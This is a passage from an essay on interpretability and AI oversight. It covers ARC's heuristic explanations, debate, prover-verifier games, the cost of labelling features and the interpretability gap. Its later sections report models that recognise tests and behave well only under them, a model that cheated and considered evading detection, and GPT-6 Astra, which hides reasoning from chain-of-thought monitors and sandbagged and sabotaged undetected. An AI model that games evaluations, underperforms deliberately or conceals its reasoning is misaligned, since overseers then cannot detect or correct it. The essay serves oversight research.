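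Writing proofs by hand for each model takes even more labour than writing explanations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features for many layers. In principle, the recipe could turn a crosscoder for any model into a proof. It tracks how far the crosscoder's account of the activations could be from the truth. If this error is at most ε in one layer, then in the next it is at most

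*K* × ε + *δ*,

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and *δ* is the new error that the layer adds.

The worst-case error grows quickly with depth. If each layer can double the existing error and add 0.01 of its own, the limit after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. The real error could be tiny, because random errors often cancel, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they don't. Gross and colleagues had run into the same problem in their one-layer models, where the worst-case error from combining several small approximations was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

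The crosscoder method gave useful guarantees for individual MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once. When the researchers penalised this in training, the strongest feature's average share of the total effect on a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. But with a stronger penalty, the crosscoder kept only half of its original fidelity in the layer they examined most closely.

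### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, funded Gross and colleagues' work but thinks provable guarantees will never be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every way in which parts of a network could interact, and that proving that structure is absent is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians generally believe it.

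ARC's alternative is the heuristic argument, or heuristic explanation, which is a best guess made by assuming there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. For the digits of π, the guess is that each digit appears one tenth of the time, and it changes if somebody finds a pattern. ARC applied this approach to the models that find the largest of several numbers, using roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof. The results were much closer to the models' true accuracy because ARC estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst.

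ARC grades such explanations by surprise accounting. The total surprise, in bits, is

surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. It takes one bit to point out that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each TRUE now has a surprise of only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

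| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Behaviour | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other. One of the two must be TRUE, so the OR always outputs TRUE. The explanation in the third row barely lowers the total, but it prepares for the one that lowers it much more.

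A scorer can confirm each of these patterns in the circuit without trusting whoever found it, but an author could still mislead a heuristic estimate by leaving things out. For example, with no information about 20 unknown digits, the best guess for their sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An author who looks at all the digits and truthfully reports only five that are nines raises the guess to 45 + 15 × 4.5 = 112.5, even if the true sum is 90. Leaving facts out of a heuristic argument can thus push the estimate in whichever direction the author wants, whereas leaving them out of a proof can only weaken its guarantee. ARC hopes to deal with selective reporting by searching thoroughly enough for structure.

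The explanations also don't have to make sense to people. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm will use it to make estimates. This avoids the problem of concepts that people have no words for, but it gives up on people understanding the network. They would have to settle for reliable answers to particular questions about it.

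### ARC's results so far

ARC now judges its methods mainly by whether they beat sampling. People can estimate a network's average output by sampling, which means running it on many random inputs, or they can try to work out the average from the weights. ARC conjectures that working from the weights can always do at least as well for the same amount of computation.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of network without running it on any input. The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, how pairs of activations vary together, and more complicated departures from a bell curve. For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes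 time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε². The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², provided ε is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

Mechanistic estimation's advantage grew as the events became rarer, which matters because the behaviours people most want to rule out are rare. But the networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing to explain. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since the method still has to be extended to trained networks.

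The evidence on trained networks is weaker. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), covers earlier work on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but did worse than the best methods that only ran the models. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, collects tiny trained networks as test cases. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

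Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so that a training process could find explanations for what training produces. He gives the second bet less than a 50% chance, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. ARC's researchers already rely heavily on AI assistance, and Christiano wants to automate their work as quickly as possible. If the second bet proved correct, AI explainers could search for explanations and a fixed rule could score them, without anyone having to trust the explainers.

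### Debate and prover-verifier training

Many explanations will never be expressed as formulas. If the explanation is that a feature represents flattery, or that a model has a hidden goal, a person or another model has to judge whether it is right. Two training methods are meant to make such judgements more reliable.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, with training that rewards whichever one convinces the judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In a debate about a feature, one model might argue that it represents flattery and the other that it represents any sentence addressed to someone. The second could cite "You left your keys here", which strongly activates the feature. The judge can see that this sentence isn't flattery without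 understanding the network, and can run the network to confirm the activation.

The evidence for debate comes from other tasks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while the debaters could read and quote them. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. In a 2025 study of four oversight games, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight of a final model 400 Elo points above the first overseer would succeed about 52% of the time with debate and between 9% and 14% with the other three games.

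A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can make an argument so long and tangled that the honest one can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The result is a theorem that assumes the answer is not too sensitive to small errors in the intermediate judgements.

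Prover-verifier training teaches a model to write answers that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that did. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the method also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. The training also needed problems with known answers. Explanations of a network could instead be tested by whether they predict the effects of interventions, but for a question such as whether a model has a hidden aim, there is no known answer to check against.

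Both methods depend on a judge who can recognise a good point. Christiano expects human oversight that relies on untrusted advice to break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when an assistant points it out. He says nobody knows when that will happen. People may also be unable to tell whether an assistant has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm.

### What people still have to trust

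Formal checks also depend on human judgement, because somebody has to choose what to check. The right answer is obvious for the models that output the largest number, but there is no agreed formula for deceiving a user or seeking power. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan requires a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world. If the function leaves out some type of harm, the model could still be dangerous even when the estimate is accurate.

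People also have to choose the inputs and the measure. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy when every sequence is equally likely, so the model could still be wrong on up to 790,000 sequences. The average doesn't limit how often those sequences come up in use, and an attacker could send only those.

These choices are still easier to examine than an explainer's motives, because people can write them down, argue about them and settle them before the explainer starts work. A verification procedure therefore reduces how much trust people need, rather than just moving it elsewhere. The benefit shrinks if people understand the network too poorly to choose a property themselves and ask an AI system to choose one, because they then have to trust that system's judgement about what matters.

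A check also becomes weaker when explainers optimise against it. If a test wrongly accepts 1% of false explanations and an explainer submits 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Training an explainer on the test finds false explanations that pass more efficiently, as happened with natural language autoencoders that reconstructed activations well from false descriptions. A correct proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it never accepts a proof of a false statement, although an explainer could still leave out the theorem that matters. Heuristic estimates are more vulnerable, so ARC's plan requires an estimator that withstands deliberate attempts to mislead it.

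The hardest claim to certify is that something is absent. To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs on fewer than one input in a million, people would need to run about three million random tests without seeing it once. Even then, they would learn nothing about a trigger that never appears in ordinary text. A proof could cover every input, but it would have to account for every interaction in the network, and existing methods can't do that for whole language models. Heuristic arguments scale better because they assume there is no further structure unless somebody points it out, but they would therefore miss a hidden aim that nobody had pointed out.

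ARC expects to have to build explanations while a model is training, to account for how training shaped the model, including any hidden triggers. It can also compare an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the surprise is much larger, there is probably more structure to find. But this comparison starts from observed behaviour, so a hidden aim that has not yet affected anything the researchers measure may leave no surprise to explain.

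## Does interpretive capacity keep pace with model complexity?

A reliable test can only check explanations that exist, so for bootstrapping to work, the supply of explanations also has to grow as fast as the models do. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

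Whether the gap between interpretive capacity and model complexity widens depends on how many units there are to explain, how much each explanation costs to produce, how much of the model's behaviour the explanations cover, and how long people need to read them. AI labour mainly lowers the cost of producing each explanation. It doesn't reduce the number of units or give people more time to read.

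### What it costs to label every feature

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published the cost of labeling features with language models. Each label took about 963 tokens of input, mostly example texts, and 30 tokens of output. A million labels cost about $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paulo and colleagues, some of whom are members of EleutherAI, later put the cost with Llama 3.1 70B at $200 per million.

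At those prices, labelling the 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder would cost between $5,400 and $116,000. Token prices change, but anyone can redo the sum. With prices in dollars per million tokens,

cost of a million labels = 963 × input price + 30 × output price.

If a model charged $5 for input and $25 for output, a million labels would cost about $5,600, and all 34 million about $190,000.

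Checking the labels costs more than writing them. The table scales up Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of scoring each label on 100 texts, together with the labelling costs above.

| Job, for 34 million features | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $6,800 | $116,000 |
| Detection scoring | $200,000 | $1.9 million |
| Fuzzing | $230,000 | $2.1 million |
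| Simulation, one token at a time | $6.4 million | $74 million |

With Llama, detection scoring costs about 30 times as much as producing the labels. The bootstrapping argument relies on the assumption that catching an error costs less than producing an explanation, which is false for labels, at least in money. The difference hardly matters here, because both are cheap for a large AI company.

These figures leave out the cost of finding the features and collecting examples of them. Larger dictionaries contain rarer features, so collecting examples takes more text. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and found that, in an average layer, 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were active fewer than 200 times, and 15% were never active. In a dictionary of 16,000, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. Some of the shortfall came from the choice of text,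 since only 1% of the larger dictionary's features were never active when the team used text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

The 34 million features are also only part of what the model represents. Amodei estimates in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the features found so far would be about 3% of the total. Money would not be the obstacle if people needed only labels, since labelling a billion features at $200 per million would cost $200,000 and detection scoring would add about $5.9 million.

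### What it costs to explain how features interact

Labels don't describe mechanisms. To learn that the "Texas" and "capital" features together lead Claude to answer "Austin", somebody has to study them together.

A set of *N* features has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or about 580 trillion for 34 million features. At $200 per million pairs, describing every pair would cost about $116 billion. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of labels but roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

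The features in most of these pairs never interact. In Paulo and colleagues' autoencoders, fewer than 60 features were active at any one token, so there were at most 60 × 59/2 = 1,770 active pairs per token. If the Claude features were equally sparse, a text of 10 million tokens could contain at most about 18 billion different pairs, or one in every 33,000 possible pairs. Many of those would be active together only by coincidence, without affecting each other or jointly affecting anything else.

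Only interactions strong enough to change the model's behaviour need explaining. If each feature has *k* of them, there are *N* × *k*/2 in total. The table gives two estimates of what explaining them would cost. The first assumes that each interaction costs as much as a label. The second assumes 90 cents each, which is what the agent HyVE cost per component with Claude, because establishing that an interaction is real usually takes an experiment.

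| Interactions per feature (*k*) | Pairs to explain | At the price of a label | At HyVE's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 170 million | $34,000 | $150 million |
| 100 | 1.7 billion | $340,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 1,000 | 17 billion | $3.4 million | $15 billion |
| Every other feature | 580 trillion | $116 billion | $520 trillion |

Explaining the interactions could be trivial or impossible, depending on *k* and on how much work each interaction needs. Explaining them in a large model would probably cost more than HyVE's price, because HyVE worked on tiny circuits that cost almost nothing to run, but the price of AI labour may keep falling.

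No one has a good estimate of *k* for a large language model, and the most encouraging evidence comes from small models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao describes how his team trained models from scratch to have sparse circuits. The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. In the sparse models, Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The circuits still worked when the team held everything else in the model at its average value over all the training text, a somewhat harder test than the one Wang and colleagues used. Many of the circuits were simple enough to understand fully in a day.

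This shows that a network can do such tasks with few interactions, but not that ordinary networks do. Gao adds that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. Ordinary networks seem messier. In the small storytelling model that researchers studied with crosscoders, the strongest feature originally accounted for an average of only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. The rest came from many weaker effects, which are risky to ignore because they could add up to something important.

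Testing pairs may not be enough either. Claude found the role of the backup head in Llama's addition circuit only when it removed that head together with two other heads. 34 million features form about 6.6 × 10²¹ possible groups of three, which is too many to test, so an explainer would need a good guess about which groups to try.

### How much can people read?

Suppose each feature interacts with 100 others and AI explainers describe all 1.7 billion interactions correctly. A person who spent six seconds on each description would need about 1,400 working years to read them all. Cheaper AI labour would produce the descriptions sooner but would not reduce the time needed to read them.

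To get through the material in one working year, people would therefore have to read summaries that each condense about 1,400 descriptions into one. An explainer can write these summaries too, but readers then have to trust that it didn't leave out anything important.

A commenter on Gao's post argues that people can't fully understand AI systems because the systems contain more detail about the world than a person can hold. Focusing only on the details relevant to a particular question doesn't solve this problem. To be sure of the answer, a person would also have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it, which would require considering all the other details too.

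A mechanical check would help, because a program could apply it to every description and report only the failures. But such checks don't yet work for large networks.

### Do explanations get worse as subject models grow?

The early evidence was discouraging. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores in OpenAI's neuron work "plummet" as the subject model gets larger. OpenAI found that training models with different activation functions (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) raised the scores, so part of the difficulty came from the models' design.

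EleutherAI saw a similar pattern when it moved from neurons to features. Labels for the features of Llama 3 8B scored worse than labels for those of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Its researchers suggested that the larger model's features might need more complicated explanations, or that its autoencoder might have had too few features for a model of that size. Only the first possibility would count against bootstrapping, since researchers can train a bigger autoencoder.

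Later results fit the second reason better. Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored higher when the autoencoder had more features. They also found that scores were lowest in the earliest layers and level through the rest of the model, so OpenAI's suggestion that later layers are harder to explain doesn't seem to apply to autoencoder features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites research in which larger autoencoders recovered more and finer features, and other research in which certain groups of neurons became more selective as the model itself grew.

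The autoencoder research measures how the tool improves while the subject model stays the same, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out. The autoencoder research also found that the improvement follows a power law, so each doubling of the dictionary removes about the same percentage of the remaining error. If a doubling removed 10%, for example, halving the error would take between six and seven doublings, or nearly 100 times as many features. Better coverage is therefore possible, but each further improvement of the same proportion requires adding more features than the last.

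Comparisons between studies can't settle whether interpretive capacity keeps pace with model complexity. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices such as which texts to use affected scores more than the differences between autoencoders that the scores were meant to measure. None of these studies used a single procedure to compare successive generations of explainers and subject models, so the trend that matters most to the bootstrapping argument remains unknown.

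### Tools that work on the newest models

Researchers have nevertheless used interpretability to answer important questions about leading models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction for test awareness by comparing the model's activations on just two prompts, and subtracted it from the activations during the tests. The model then behaved badly about 8% of the time.

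The team understood very little of the rest of the model and didn't need to. The simple direction also worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, despite the years of research on them.

In 2026 Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. Both halves of an autoencoder start as copies of the model being studied, so in that respect the method automatically keeps pace with new models.

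The method doesn't become more efficient, though. To describe every token of a transcript, a model the same size as the one being interpreted still has to write about 500 times as much text as the transcript itself. Anthropic considers the method impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training, so auditors have to choose which activations to read.

Other evidence suggests that interpretive capacity may not keep pace. Much of what developers know about their models' reasoning comes from the chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. Reading this text takes far less work than interpreting activations. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain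 of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a "substantial decrease" from the model's system card, OpenAI's longer safety document. The news site Forkast puts Astra's score for controlling its chain of thought at 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast also attributes the loss of legibility to recurrent depth, a technique in which a model does more computation internally before it writes anything. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention the technique.

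OpenAI gives several reasons to interpret these results cautiously. The worst results came from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. The lower rate is hard to interpret because, if monitors rely on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there may be flagged less often.

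A less informative chain of thought removes an easily obtained source of evidence and leaves more for interpretability to do, though it doesn't make activations harder to read. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond the chain of thought. The jump happened within one generation of models, which leaves little time to develop these methods.

### How much of a model do people need to understand?

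Amodei describes a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". In 2025 he was willing to bet strongly that within five to ten years, interpretability would be a reliable way to find problems even in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan of the model. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On these dates, interpretability could become reliable at least three years after such systems arrive.

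He wanted more researchers to enter the field and governments to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Democratic countries could then use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability before they built the most powerful systems. That lead would not close a gap of three years or more unless research also sped up. AI labour is an obvious way to speed it up, but the systems that could supply the most labour are the ones he wants people to understand first.

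Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the 2026 auditing game, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the planted motive in at most 15% of runs when they couldn't search the training data. This was only one game and one kind of agent, but that rate is far below what reliable detection would require. But Amodei adds that the race is not all or nothing, since each advance makes it possible to diagnose more problems.

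Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped aiming for a complete explanation of models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several technical reasons. Sparse autoencoders leave a significant error that shows no sign of disappearing. Networks compensate when researchers remove a component, so the results of these experiments are hard to interpret. Models now also work through long conversations and use tools, which makes the algorithms researchers need to explain much more complicated.

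The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It learned little about their usefulness from the usual measures of progress, such as reconstruction error, and more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still thinks autoencoders are good for finding things nobody had thought to look for. It now prefers to start with a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether the problem gets smaller.

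If that approach is enough, the 580 trillion pairs matter much less. The work would grow with the number of questions people need to ask about a model, and that number might not grow very fast. But partial tools can't rule out a hidden aim, because that would require understanding the whole network. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that if people get the early stages right, they can be fairly confident that the current system isn't sabotaging them. He thought this might also make them more confident in the next generation, but he wasn't sure.

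Gao thinks the field has given up on full understanding too soon. He compares using partial tools to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture can mislead. A proper debugger lets the programmer see at once which assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so people will need to know why a safety method works to predict when it will stop working.

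He acknowledges that there is far to go, since every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, and they have to use weaker ones. He plans to start with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the small 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, and use what researchers learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. This is also a kind of bootstrapping, but researchers carry forward knowledge of how networks work, so they don't have to trust the earlier model. Nanda's team doubts that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough at the scale of leading ones.

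The two sides are closer than they may seem, because Nanda's team regards the ambitious approach as one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to abandon it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. One of Gao's supporters wrote that a research programme should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour". People who expect that labour to arrive in time have a reason to prepare methods that would be too slow for humans alone, while those who don't have more reason to prefer partial tools that work today.

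### Does the labour grow faster than the task?

When models become more capable, they can do more interpretive work, but they also become harder to explain. Which effect is larger determines whether the gap narrows. A simple way to express it is

coverage = (labour per month × share spent on interpretation × months available) / work required.

Suppose each generation supplies ten times as much labour as the last and has four times as many features. If the work grows in proportion to the number of features, coverage rises by a factor of 10/4, or 2.5. If it grows with the square of that number, the work becomes 16 times as large and coverage falls to 10/16 of its previous level.

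How fast the work grows depends on whether *k*, the number of interactions per feature, stays the same as models grow. If it does, the work grows only in proportion to the number of features, and a steady increase in labour can keep up. If *k* rises in proportion to the number of features, the work grows with the square of that number. Measuring *k* in models of several sizes would therefore be more informative about bootstrapping than another comparison of label scores.

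The other terms depend on what developers do. In the favourable case, where coverage rises by a factor of 2.5, halving the share of AI labour spent on interpretation would reduce that factor to 1.25. If the next model also arrived in half the time, coverage would fall to 0.625 of its previous level, as in the unfavourable case. The gap could widen even if models got better at interpretation faster than they got harder to interpret.

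Leike's question of whether models become useful before they become dangerous also matters here. Astra's greater control over its chain of thought suggests that models' ability to conceal information can improve quickly, while research agents still need people to define what a good result would be. Even if the forecast that interpretability research will be automated between 2027 and 2030 is right, models could learn to hide what developers want to find before that happens.

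Delay has a similar effect. Unless developers use a new model to interpret itself, the labour of explaining it before release must come from models at least one generation older. In the example, the previous generation supplies a tenth of the labour that the new one could. Developers can either wait for the older models to finish the work or use the new model before anyone has explained it.
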